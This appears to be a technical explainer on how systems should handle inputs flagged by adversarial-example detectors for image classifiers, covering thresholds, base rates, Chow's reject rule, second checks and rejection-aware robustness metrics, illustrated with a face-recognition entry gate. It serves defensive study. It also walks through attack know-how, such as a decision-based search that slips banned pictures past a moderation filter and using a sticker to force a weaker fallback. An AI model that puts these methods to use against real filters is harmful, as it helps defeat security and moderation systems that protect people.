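# Responding to Detected Adversarial Inputs: Rejecting the Classification or Checking It Again

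## What a detector's flag means and what can follow it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. If the classifier is built from a deep neural network, someone can make it return a wrong label by altering the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which scores how suspicious each input looks and flags those that score high enough. The system can then withhold the flagged input's label, run another test, ask a person, or use the label anyway.

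An office building might have a camera at its entry gate, with a classifier that compares each face with those of enrolled staff and returns a name or "unknown". The gate opens if the classifier returns a name. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a gate like this among the settings that need protection from an attacker who alters an unauthorised face until the classifier classifies it as an authorised one.

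An attacker can alter an image in two ways. Somebody with access to the cable between camera and classifier could change many pixels by a tiny amount each. The largest change allowed in such an attack is its perturbation budget, written ε, which depends on the distance measure used. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under L2, the budget caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate most of it on a few pixels. A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only inside one limited region, for instance with a printed sticker on a cap or, in the stock example, on a stop sign.

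A tampered input is not always an adversarial example, and the difference matters a good deal. If the intruder puts on the sticker and the classifier still returns "unknown", the tampering has failed, and the input is not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

### From a score to a flag

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, give a concrete rule for turning a score into a flag. They copy the classifier and train the copy, which they call a verifier, to recover the true label from attacked images. When a new image x arrives, the original classifier picks a label, and the score measures how little support the verifier gives to that same label:

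A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the label that the classifier picked)

Suppose the gate's classifier returns "Anna Berg". If the verifier assigns Anna Berg a probability of 0.9, the score A(x) is 0.1, and if it assigns 0.05, the score is 0.95. The detector flags the image when A(x) reaches a threshold τ.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set τ by running a batch of untampered images through both networks and taking the score that 95% of them stay below. The false alarm rate, which is the share of untampered images that raise a flag, is then about 5%. They compute a separate τ for each label because the verifier supports some labels less strongly than others, even on untampered images. Labels with fewer than 20 calibration images share a single threshold, so a gate with three photographs per employee would use that threshold for everyone. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for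 Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text together, sets its threshold in the same way, using a 2% false alarm rate as its example. It uses only clean images because nobody knows beforehand what the attacks will look like.

The operator chooses the false alarm rate, and the detection rate, meaning the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags, follows from that choice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flagged 38.8% of the successful attacks. At 1%, it flagged 21.5%. Raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and lowering it does the opposite.

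Those figures are for L∞ attacks, the type the verifier was trained on. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 at the same 5% setting was 2.7%, so the detector flagged doctored images less often than unaltered ones. On STL-10, another photograph collection, it flagged 62% under the same type of attack. None of these numbers would apply to faces at a gate, but they show that a missing flag is weak evidence that an image is unaltered.

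Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector that flags everything catches every attack, so a detection rate on its own is worthless. Their method starts from a declared budget, which limits how much the attacker can change an image. A small change cannot push an image far past the boundary between two labels, so the detector flags inputs close to that boundary, where the top label scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. With a larger budget, it must flag a wider band, which also contains many unaltered images. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors flagged every successful attack within the budget, but the false alarm rate rose from about 15% at an L2 budget of 0.05 to about 93% at 0.5.

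### Four kinds of flagged input

A flag means that the detector's score crossed the threshold. It doesn't establish whether anyone tampered with the image or whether the label is wrong. Each of the four possible combinations would call for a different response if it were known to apply.

| Flagged input | At the gate | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered, correctly labelled | Anna Berg arrives in low sun and the label is "Anna Berg" | Use the label |
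| Untampered, mislabelled | Anna arrives and the label is a colleague's name | Withhold the label and find out who she is; no security measures |
| Tampered, mislabelled | An intruder's sticker produces "Anna Berg" | Withhold the label and respond to an attack |
| Tampered, correctly labelled | An intruder's sticker fails and the label is "unknown" | Use the label, and still respond to an attack |

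The detection rate and the false alarm rate do not fit this table well. The false alarm rate combines the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compute theirs over the full CIFAR-10 test set, including images the classifier mislabels without any attack. A flag on one of those images happens to be useful, because the wrong label should be withheld. The classifier in *Learning to Verify* mislabels about 7% of untampered CIFAR-10 images, enough in principle to account for every flag in a 5% false alarm rate. But some of those flags almost certainly fall on correctly labeled images, because the verifier is right on only 85.7% of untampered images and the classifier on 93%, so when exactly one of the two is right, it is more often the classifier. Neither rate covers the last row of the table, since the detection rate counts only successful attacks and the false alarm rate counts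 only untampered images.

The last row matters more for some classifiers than for others. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to return the label if some measure of certainty M(x) is at least t and otherwise answer "don't know". Pang and colleagues then ask what M should measure. Most earlier detectors looked for tampering, on the assumption that a tampered image is mislabelled. That assumption almost always holds for an ordinary classifier. When Pang and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with a ten-step search for the most damaging change, it labelled 0.22% of the attacked images correctly.

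It fails for classifiers that have had adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. With this training, the same architecture labelled 53.58% of the attacked images correctly, so a perfect tampering detector placed in front of it would discard more correct labels than wrong ones. Pang and colleagues conclude that a system should reject inputs that it is likely to mislabel, whatever the cause.

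Later models have strengthened the point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, all tested with a standard battery of four attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. On average, the models kept the correct label on 53.44% of the test images, and the best kept it on 75.28%. For the best model, about three in four attacked images belong in the last row.

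Adversarial training also increases the number of cases in the second row. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, the standard network mislabelled 4.6% of untampered images, and the adversarially trained one mislabelled 17.3%. The more a developer hardens the classifier, the less reliably tampering indicates a wrong label, because the classifier labels more tampered images correctly and mislabels more untampered ones.

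Pang and colleagues measured how well a perfect signal would work by scoring each image with the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, which no working system can look up. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly. Accuracy on the attacked images that remained was 88.75%. When they used the classifier's ordinary confidence, the probability it gives to its own chosen label, accuracy under the same limit was 57.23%, hardly better than with no rejection.

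*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) makes an older, opposing argument that detecting the attack is often worth more than getting the label right. It argues that a correct label on an attacked image is useful only if both the supplier of the image and the recipient of the label are honest. For example, if an intruder at a gate supplies the image himself, no honest party is waiting for the correct label, "unknown", and the gate stays shut whether or not the system returns it.

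An attacker with access to the cable might instead try to lock Anna out by altering her picture on its way to the classifier. If the attack fails and the label is still "Anna Berg", rejecting the image because someone tampered with it would lock her out anyway. Miller and colleagues add that an attacker's change may even happen to correct a wrong label, because an attacker who intercepts images automatically knows only the label that the classifier would give, not the true one.

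The two papers mostly address different questions. Pang and colleagues have the stronger argument about when to act on the label, which depends on whether the label is right. The decision to call security, keep the footage or cut off the sender depends instead on whether somebody is attacking, so a failed attack matters as much as a successful one. A single flag has to inform both decisions, which is one reason to separate them in the design.

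### What can follow a flag

The response that takes the least work is to use the label anyway and log the flag. This can be reasonable when attacks are rare and a wrong label does little harm, because acting on every flag may cause more trouble than the attacks would. The best response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common attacks are.

Rejection means withholding the label. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, the system also does not try to reconstruct what the picture showed before the attack. Miller and colleagues note that well-designed biometric systems already work like this. They deny access when a face or voice fits its nearest match poorly, because their designers consider wrongly admitting someone much worse than wrongly refusing them. An attacker probing the system also learns less from a rejection than from a label.

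A second check runs a further test on the flagged image before the system decides. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (2023) describes one such test, using a doctored stop sign as an example. The main network classifies the sign as a speed limit of 70. A second, simpler model gives its three most likely labels (stop, roundabout and no entry). The main network's label is not among them, so the system treats the image as forged. That design compares the two models on every image, but an operator could run the comparison only on flagged ones. A check can also use a new image. Miller and colleagues recommend a new scan when a medical image looks tampered with, and the gate could ask Anna to take off her cap and look up again. This works against a sticker, but an intruder on the cable can alter the second picture as easily as the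 first.

The remaining option is to ask a person. A guard can compare the face itself with the staff photograph, but this takes the guard's time and makes people queue.

*Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020) describes a defence that keeps a history of the images each user submits and looks for near-copies that suggest someone is probing the classifier. It mentions blocking and a second model as possible reactions, but instead returns a deliberately wrong label so that the attacker believes the attack has worked. This seems a bad idea at a gate, since every false alarm would give an honest employee somebody else's name.

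Unlike the other responses, rejection leaves the decision unmade. A gate must still be either open or shut, so when the classifier gives no name, a fallback has to determine which. Zhang and colleagues give a fallback for each of their settings: a human reviewer for uploaded images, an additional proof of identity for biometric gates, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Miller and colleagues have the car slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A second check also needs a fallback for when its result is unclear, as does a guard who is unsure.

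When the detector flags an image, the gate's security depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a badge reader, an intruder with a stolen badge doesn't need to evade the detector. He can wear a crude sticker to trigger the flag on purpose, then use the badge. If the fallback is the guard, someone has to decide what the gate does when the guard is off duty.

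## Working out how many flags are false and whether a second check pays

When a detector flags an input, the operator needs to know the probability that the input is an attack. A published detection rate instead gives the probability that the detector will flag an attack. When attacks are rare, these two probabilities can differ by a factor of several hundred.

To get from one to the other, let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all incoming images that are successful attacks. Let D be the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Among N images, the detector correctly flags D × bN attacks, and it also flags F × (1 − b)N untampered images. (This leaves out failed attacks, which neither rate covers.) Dividing the real flags by all the flags gives

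share of flags that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of an attack after a flag = odds before the flag × D/F

The ratio D/F depends on the detector and its threshold. The odds before the flag depend on how often people attack the system, which the detector's designer usually cannot know.

Security researchers worked this out long ago for software that searches network logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, the share of real alarms falls only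 from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of these systems.

### The verifier and its test

Image detectors have much higher false alarm rates than one in 100,000. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a good example for the formula because they tested it against adaptive attacks at fixed false alarm rates.

At each step of the verifier's training, a search procedure alters an image by up to 8/255 per colour value to find a version that makes the classifier return a particular wrong label and makes the verifier miss the true one. The search also favours versions that resemble genuine images of the wrong label inside the classifier. It measures this resemblance with "activation signatures", which record how up to 256 selected internal values of the classifier behave on genuine images of each label. The verifier learns from these altered images,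 while another part of the training objective keeps its outputs on unaltered images close to the classifier's. The finished system doesn't need the signatures and runs each new image through each network once.

The signatures didn't improve detection. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 57.2% of successful attacks with them and 51.1% without them, though they did improve accuracy on untampered images. Training on attacks aimed at the verifier mattered far more for detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training, the share of attacks the detector accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

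For the main test, they collected 1,000 successful attacks in each of three training runs, 100 aimed at each of the ten labels. They used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so the attack caused every wrong label in the test. It took 80 steps and targeted both networks at once. The detection rates given earlier, 38.8% at the 5% setting and 21.5% at the 1% setting, are averages over the three runs. Two other L∞ attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results.

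A detection rate of 38.8% is low, but the alternatives did much worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four older kinds of detector, each through its own score. At the same 5% setting, the best of them flagged 0.6% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

The L2 attack that the verifier mostly missed on CIFAR-10 uses Carlini and Wagner's method, which papers usually call CW. The verifier flagged 1.43% of these attacks at the 1% setting and 2.73% at the 5% setting. At the 5% setting, D/F in the odds formula is about 0.55, so a flag nearly halves the odds of an attack.

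### A million images

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 images, 100 of which are successful L∞ attacks, and nobody has tampered with the rest. At the 5% setting, the detector flags about 39 of the attacks and 5% of the 999,900 other images, or about 50,000. The table gives the same calculation for the 1% setting, and for a stream in which one image in ten is a successful attack.

| Successful attacks per million images | False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Share of flags that are real |
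|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 50,000 | 39 | 61 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 1% | about 10,000 | 22 | 78 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 38,800 | 61,200 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 21,500 | 78,500 | about 70% |

With 100 attacks, about one flag in 1,300 is real at the 5% setting and one in 465 at the 1% setting. Few reviewers would stay attentive for long at either rate. At the 5% setting, the detector also misses 61 of the 100 attacks, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that an image is an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 15,500.

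The detector is the same in the last two rows, but about half or more of its flags there are real. A laboratory test can therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured detection on 1,000 attacked and 2,000 untampered images. On that mixture, about 80% of the flags at the 5% setting would be real, but that share doesn't apply to a gate where attacks are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision, its term for the share of flags that are real, but warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many attacks.

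*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against faked audio and video. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If only one in a thousand is an attack, the defence must interfere with no more than 0.1% of harmless interactions, a tenth of the earlier rate, to keep about the same precision.

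Since operators rarely know their base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests running the defence only where a decision matters, because attacks make up a larger share of the traffic there. At the gate, this could mean running the detector only when the classifier returns a name. An image labelled "unknown" doesn't open the gate, so skipping those images removes their false alarms without making a break-in easier.

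The false alarm rate is also uncertain. *PASA* (2024), which describes another adversarial example detector, notes that a threshold chosen for a certain false alarm rate is very unlikely to produce the same rate on new images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed at 5% and measured 5.55% on CIFAR-10, a difference that would add 5,500 false alarms per million images. Their test images came from the same collection as the images they used to set the threshold. The difference would probably be larger for a camera used in winter light for the first time.

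### What each response costs

It would be too quick to conclude that an operator with few real flags should ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the difficulty for computer networks with few hackers among their users: acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but a detector whose alarms nobody acts on is useless. Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. For a single flagged image, let

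- p be the chance that the label is wrong,
- L the cost of using a wrong label,
- r the cost of a rejection, including whatever the fallback costs,
- k the cost of running a second check,
- e the chance that the label is wrong and the check passes it anyway,
- u the chance that the check settles nothing, so that the system rejects after all.

If using a correct label costs nothing, the expected costs are:

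| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Use the label | pL |
| Reject | r |
| Check | k + eL + ur |

The formula counts k for every check. It adds L if the system goes on to use a wrong label, which has chance e, and r if the system falls back on a rejection, which has chance u. In all other cases, it assumes that the system ends up with a correct label, but some checks can't provide one. If a check shows that the person at the gate isn't Anna Berg but can't show who it is, the case counts toward u. A second photograph without the cap might produce the right name, which would keep u lower.

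The formula treats r as a constant, though it could also vary from image to image, for example with the size of the perturbation.

### Chow's rule

Leaving the check aside, rejecting is cheaper than using the label when pL is greater than r, which is the same as

p > r/L

This is Chow's reject rule. To design a character recognition system, Chow (1957) gave a weight to each kind of outcome (error, rejection and correct recognition) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual modern version, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold. That threshold is 1 − r/L in the notation above. If a wrong label is fifty times as bad as a rejection, the system should use a label only when it is at least 98% likely to be right.

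The rule needs a value for the loss from a rejection, which can be hard to set. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention applications where the losses from errors and rejections are measured in different units. At the gate, an error can lead to a burglary, while a rejection adds minutes to a queue. An operator can instead set a maximum error rate for the labels that the system uses, and then reject as few images as possible within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in both cases is to reject images whose expected loss is above a cut-off, so an operator who sets a maximum error rate is indirectly choosing a value of r/L.

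Finding p is a more serious problem. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and that it is not appropriate when they are estimated from data. Adversarial examples are close to the worst case for such estimates, because the attacker can both change the label and raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong one. The classifier's probability is therefore a bad source for p on a flagged image.

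When probabilities are estimated, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer an approach by Tortorella that chooses the threshold from the costs and the measured rates of correct and false detections. This approach also works for the detector's threshold. With 100 attacks per million images, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting catches 17 more attacks and adds 40,000 false alarms, or about 2,300 false alarms per extra attack caught. If the system rejects everything it flags, and attacks are the only concern, the move is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than about 2,300 false rejections. With one image in ten attacked, the move adds only about two false alarms per extra attack caught, and the 5% setting is the better choice for almost any gate.

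Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, apply Chow's costs directly to attacks. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, which lies between 0 and ½ because their classifier chooses between two labels and a random guess would be wrong half the time. They train the classifier and the rejection rule against the altered version of each image that causes the greatest loss. Here p no longer describes an average image, because the attacker looks for an input that the system mislabels and doesn't reject. If there is none within the budget, the attacker can still try to force a rejection, which costs c.

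### An example with three responses

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the loss is L = 1000 for a wrong label, r = 20 for a rejection and k = 2 for a check, and that one check in five is inconclusive (u = 0.2). The expected loss is then 1000p for using the label, 20 for rejecting, and 2 + 1000e + 0.2 × 20 = 6 + 1000e for checking.

Checking is cheaper than rejecting only if 6 + 1000e is less than 20, and so only while e is below 1.4%. In general, the limit is

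e < ((1 − u)r − k) / L

If k is 16 or more in this example, the limit is zero or negative, and even a check that never passes a wrong label costs at least as much as rejecting. The limit also shrinks as L grows, because a check saves only part of the cost of a rejection but risks the full cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, e has to be below 0.14%.

The check must also be cheaper than using the label, so p − e must exceed 0.6%. The next table combines the two conditions. Its last column, the limit on e divided by p, is the largest share of wrong labels the check can let through and still be the cheapest response.

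| Chance that the label is wrong (p) | Cost of using the label | Cost of rejecting | Checking is cheapest if e is below | Share of wrong labels the check may pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 1.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 1.4% | 2.8% |

A mediocre check is good enough when most flagged images have correct labels, because it mainly has to release those images without a rejection. When half the labels are wrong, the check has to catch more than 97% of the wrong ones. Keeping u at 0.2 in the last row is also a favorable assumption. With that many wrong labels, a check could settle four cases in five only if it often supplied the right label itself.

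### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones

In the example, p is the chance that the label is wrong for any reason. Classifiers make many mistakes without an attacker, so the base-rate calculation, which counts only attacks, understates p. With 100 attacks per million images, 0.08% of flags at the 5% setting are real. Using 0.08% as p gives an expected loss of 0.8 for using the label and 20 for rejecting it, which would imply that the operator should ignore every flag.

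Vashagh and Razavi-Far's classifier has a 7% error rate, so it would mislabel about 3,500 of the 50,000 false alarms even if the detector chose them at random, compared with 39 attacks. Nearly all the wrong labels that rejecting or checking prevents in this stream would therefore be ordinary mistakes.

Detectors probably do better than random at finding natural errors. *AdvCheck* (2023) tested several adversarial example detectors on images that a CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong without any attack. One set of 500 came from the training data, and another imitated the effects of weather. The older detectors flagged around 70% of these images on average, and the paper's own method flagged up to 97%. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) gives a plausible reason. It found that when an image was flipped horizontally, the classifier's probabilities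 stayed stable if the label was right and fluctuated if it was wrong, so one instability score can detect both natural and malicious errors.

This changes the decision. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.5% of untampered images, and its detector flags 70% of those mistakes with an overall false alarm rate of 5%. Both assumptions are invented, though the second is loosely based on AdvCheck's average. In a million images, the classifier makes about 5,000 ordinary mistakes, and the detector flags 3,500 of them. With the 39 attacks included, p is about 7% for a flagged image and 0.16% for an unflagged one. At the costs in the example, using a flagged label costs about 71 on average, and using an unflagged one costs 1.6. The system should therefore act on the flags, even though only one in 1,300 flagged images is an attack.

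Unless its detector flagged most of its mistakes, the 7% classifier would also be wrong on more than 2% of unflagged inputs, so at these costs Chow's rule would reject those labels too. That is a reason to get a better classifier before defending against attackers.

Ordinary mistakes are also easier for a second check to catch. A photograph in bad light can fool both the classifier and the check by accident, but an adaptive attacker searches for images that fool both. The 2019 paper on image transformations quotes an earlier warning that if an adversarial example can fool a classifier, it makes sense that one can fool a classifier and a detector together. The results for the four older detectors in *Learning to Verify* support this, and there is no obvious reason why a second check would be exempt. An operator who measures e on ordinary mistakes, or on attacks that ignore the check, will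 underestimate it.

A second check gives the attacker a new way to get a wrong label accepted. If the system uses the labels of flagged images that pass the check, he no longer has to evade the detector, as he would if the system rejected every flagged image. He can concentrate on fooling the classifier and the check.

How much this matters depends on the base rate. With 100 attacks per million images, attacks make up 0.08% of the flagged images at the 5% setting. Even if all of them passed the check, e would rise by 0.08 percentage points, well within the 1.4% limit, and whether checking is better than rejecting would depend on how well the check handles ordinary mistakes. With one image in ten attacked, 46% of the flagged images are attacks, and the check must stop 97% of them to stay within the limit, even if it makes no other errors. A check that passed 57% of attacks, as the verifier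 did, would raise e to about 26% and the cost of checking to about 270, compared with 20 for rejecting. This estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because the flagged attacks are the ones the detector caught, and a similar check might stop a larger share of them than of attacks in general, but it would have to stop nearly all of them for checking to be better than rejecting.

A weakness of the calculation for rare attacks is that it uses one value of L for every wrong label. An ordinary mistake at the gate usually confuses two employees who are both allowed to enter, while an attacker picks the label that does the most damage. If a successful attack costs 100,000 rather than 1000, those 0.08 percentage points add about 78 to the expected cost of checking, which makes rejecting cheaper. The base rate can also rise after the operator measures it, because an attacker who discovers that his images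 pass the check can send as many more as he likes.

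## Rejecting the prediction

If a system rejects every flagged image, an attacker gains nothing by fooling the classifier unless the image also avoids being flagged. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) argue in *Playing it Safe* that rejection is enough for many applications, because a model under attack doesn't have to find the right answer as long as it can signal that it is uncertain. The system then relies on a fallback, so the argument holds only if the fallback is safe.

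Rejection is also quick, because once the detector has produced a score, the system only has to compare it with the threshold. Producing the score can take longer. One of the more robust methods needs 22 passes through the network for each image.

### What a rejection tells an attacker

Miller and colleagues claim that an attacker learns less from a rejection than from a label, which is plausible when the attacker is trying to copy a classifier. In their example, someone copies a commercial classifier by sending it images and training his own network on the labels it returns. This can take ten thousand queries or more, and a rejected query gives him no label to train on. Miller and colleagues add that the best-known attack of this kind used random images, which should be easy to flag because they resemble no genuine input.

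Rejection is much weaker against an attacker who only needs to find the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. Suppose a photo-sharing site publishes pictures that its classifier labels as harmless and holds back the ones its detector flags. The attacker sees no labels or scores, only whether his picture appears. He takes a harmless picture that the site publishes and a banned one that it holds back, and uploads an equal blend of the two. If the blend appears, he next tries one closer to the banned picture. If it doesn't, he tries one closer to the harmless picture. Each answer halves the remaining gap, so ten uploads locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. From there he can make small random changes, keep those that the site still publishes, and gradually move closer to the banned picture. Researchers call this a decision-based attack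 because it uses only the system's final answers.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a label from a list of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits. Withholding labels may therefore slow this attacker down, but it doesn't stop him. A system that returns either a label or a rejection also reveals, with every answer, whether the detector flagged the image. If the system instead returned every label and logged the flags silently, it would reveal nothing about the detector.

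The operator can partly hide whether the system rejected an image. If the gate simply stays shut in both cases, an intruder can't tell a rejection from a classification of "unknown". But if a rejection switches on the badge reader and "unknown" doesn't, the intruder can tell them apart. Keeping a history of each user's images, as the 2020 defence that looks for near-copies does, would at least make a long search easier to notice.

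### Counting rejected attacks as free

Standard robust error, the usual measure of robustness, counts a rejection as an error. It is the share of images for which some altered version within the budget ε gets anything other than the right label.

Laidlaw and Feizi replace this with two measures. Natural error is the share of untampered images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter, within ε, so that the classifier returns a wrong label instead of rejecting them. They minimise the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error. A larger λ suits applications in which wrong labels are dangerous and rejections do little harm.

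Later work combined the two into robust error with detection. An image x with true label y counts as an error if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ within ε of x

where f returns either a label or a rejection. The first condition covers the untampered image, so rejecting it is an error. The second covers every altered version, and there a rejection is always acceptable, even if the change is minute and the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. Chow's rule, in contrast, charges for every rejection.

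With errors counted in this way, rejecting more images raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove this for a classifier with two labels in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. They keep the boundary between the labels fixed and enlarge the region in which the classifier abstains. Any untampered image in the added region that used to get the right label now counts towards the nominal error, their name for natural error. Any attacked image there that used to get a wrong label no longer counts towards the adversarial error. The result holds however the region was chosen, provided that both kinds of image occur in it. Four classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed the same trade-off with ten labels. As the confidence needed for acceptance rose towards 100%, the classifiers ended up rejecting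 everything, with a nominal error of 100% and an adversarial error of zero.

Al Makdah and colleagues conclude too broadly that abstaining can improve robustness only at the expense of nominal performance. Their proof compares a rejection region only with larger regions that contain it, so a rule that rejects different images could do better on both measures. Their example with one-dimensional data supports this possibility, since the best region had a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one at the same nominal error.

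### Choosing which images to reject

Laidlaw and Feizi start with a simple rule that, like Zhang and colleagues' detector, singles out images close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. It rejects every image within a distance γ of the boundary of an adversarially trained classifier. The natural error is the share of images that the classifier mislabels or that lie within γ of the boundary. The adversarial error is at most the share that the classifier mislabels or that lie within ε − γ of it.

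Measuring the distance to the boundary is slow, because it means running an attack on every incoming image to see whether a small change flips the label. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore propose CARL (Combined Abstention Robustness Learning), which makes "reject" an extra output of the network. During training on attacked images, one version of CARL uses the loss

−log(probability of the true label + probability of "reject")

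This is low whenever those two outputs together have most of the probability, so the network learns both to label and to reject, and needs only one pass per image. Laidlaw and Feizi tested CARL against six attacks that tried to cause a wrong label and avoid rejection, and found that it had lower natural and adversarial errors than the distance rule.

Pang and colleagues try to estimate the signal that worked so well in their comparison, the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. They attach a small extra network that outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and train it on images with known labels so that

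rectified confidence = confidence × A

comes close to the probability of the true label. If the classifier gives an intruder's picture a probability of 0.8 for "Anna Berg" and 0.15 for the true label, "unknown", the ideal A is 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. If the classifier's label is right, the ideal A is 1.

A short proof shows why this might work. When the classifier's confidence is above ½, the true label's probability is also above ½ if the classifier is right, and below ½ if it is wrong, because the probabilities of all the other labels add up to less than ½. A perfect estimate of the true label's probability would therefore separate right labels from wrong ones at ½. Pang and colleagues extend this to imperfect estimates by showing that if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, the separation still holds for all images with a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), which is about 0.53 for ξ = 0.1.

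The guarantee is weaker than it looks because an operator can't check whether A is accurate on a particular image, and an attacker can search for images on which it isn't. Pang and colleagues report that only about half of their attacked images met the conditions. Their main experiments used a single threshold on the rectified confidence, which makes the share of rejected images easier to control.

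The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results as accuracy on the images that the system accepted, with the threshold set to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled images. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. CCAT, published by Stutz, Hein and Schiele in 2020, trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and then rejects images classified with low confidence. The multi-target attack targets different wrong labels in turn.

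| Method | Untampered | Attack, 8/255 | Attack, 16/255 | Multi-target attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | 85.5% | 51.7% | 30.4% | 46.2% |
| CCAT | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| TRADES, ordinary confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 54.8% |

CARL did worse than a plain confidence threshold on a well-trained network. CCAT is designed to handle attacks unlike those in training, and it held up best when the attacker doubled the budget, but it did badly against the multi-target attack. Rectifying the confidence gained about one percentage point.

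None of the attacks in the table was designed to evade the rejection rule. In a separate test, Pang and colleagues looked for the smallest L∞ change that both fooled the classifier and passed the rectified-confidence check. It was about 2.6 times as large as the change needed to fool the classifier alone. This ratio probably overstates the method's robustness, because the attack had to reach a rectified confidence above the median for training images, whereas a working threshold would accept nearly all correctly labelled images.

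### The flaw in free rejections

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that CCAT could score well on the existing measures while rejecting images that an attacker had barely changed. They tested it on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of untampered images, and its robust error with detection was 24.5%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one altered version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, or about five steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

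The two rejection rates are compatible because untampered images rarely vary in the particular way that lowers CCAT's confidence, while an attacker can deliberately search for that variation. Robust error with detection does not count the resulting rejections as errors, so neither the training nor the test gives a developer any reason to prevent them.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that does charge for it, the total robust loss. They give each rejection a cost ℓ(s) between 0 and 1, where s is the size of the change that the attacker made. The loss on one image is

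- 1 if some altered version within ε gets a wrong label and the system accepts it,
- otherwise the highest ℓ(s) among the versions that the system rejects,
- and 0 if the system labels every version correctly.

The total robust loss is the average loss over all images. The attacker can now do damage in two ways, by getting a wrong label accepted or by forcing a rejection, and the measure counts whichever causes the greater loss.

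Chen and colleagues assume that ℓ(s) never increases as s grows. Their reasoning is that a system should be able to label a slightly altered image correctly, while for a heavily altered one a rejection may be the best available answer. They use two kinds of cost:

step: ℓ(s) = 1 if s ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp: ℓ(s) = (1 − s/ε)^t

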